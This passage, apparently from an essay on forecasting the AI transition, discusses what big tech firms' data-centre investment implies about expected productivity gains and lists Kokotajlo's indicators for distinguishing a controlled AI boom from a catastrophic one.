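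Investment should give one of the earliest signals, because companies must build data centres before they can sell what the centres produce. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate what the largest American technology companies must expect in order to justify their spending. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match it. In the model, the spending makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7 and has a 50 percent chance of starting in each of two years, or 75 percent overall.

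This is evidence about what the companies believe, and they may be wrong. A boom of that size also might not raise world growth much. If the sector made up 1 percent of world output, multiplying its production by 2.7 would give total output a one-time increase of 1.7 percent.

None of these series distinguishes a boom that people control from one that ends in catastrophe. To tell them apart, Kokotajlo suggests watching other features of the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures come first, how much the leading AI systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many projects are near the front, and how quickly the world is changing. Forecasters can follow all of these without waiting for output statistics, but they have no agreed way to measure most of them.
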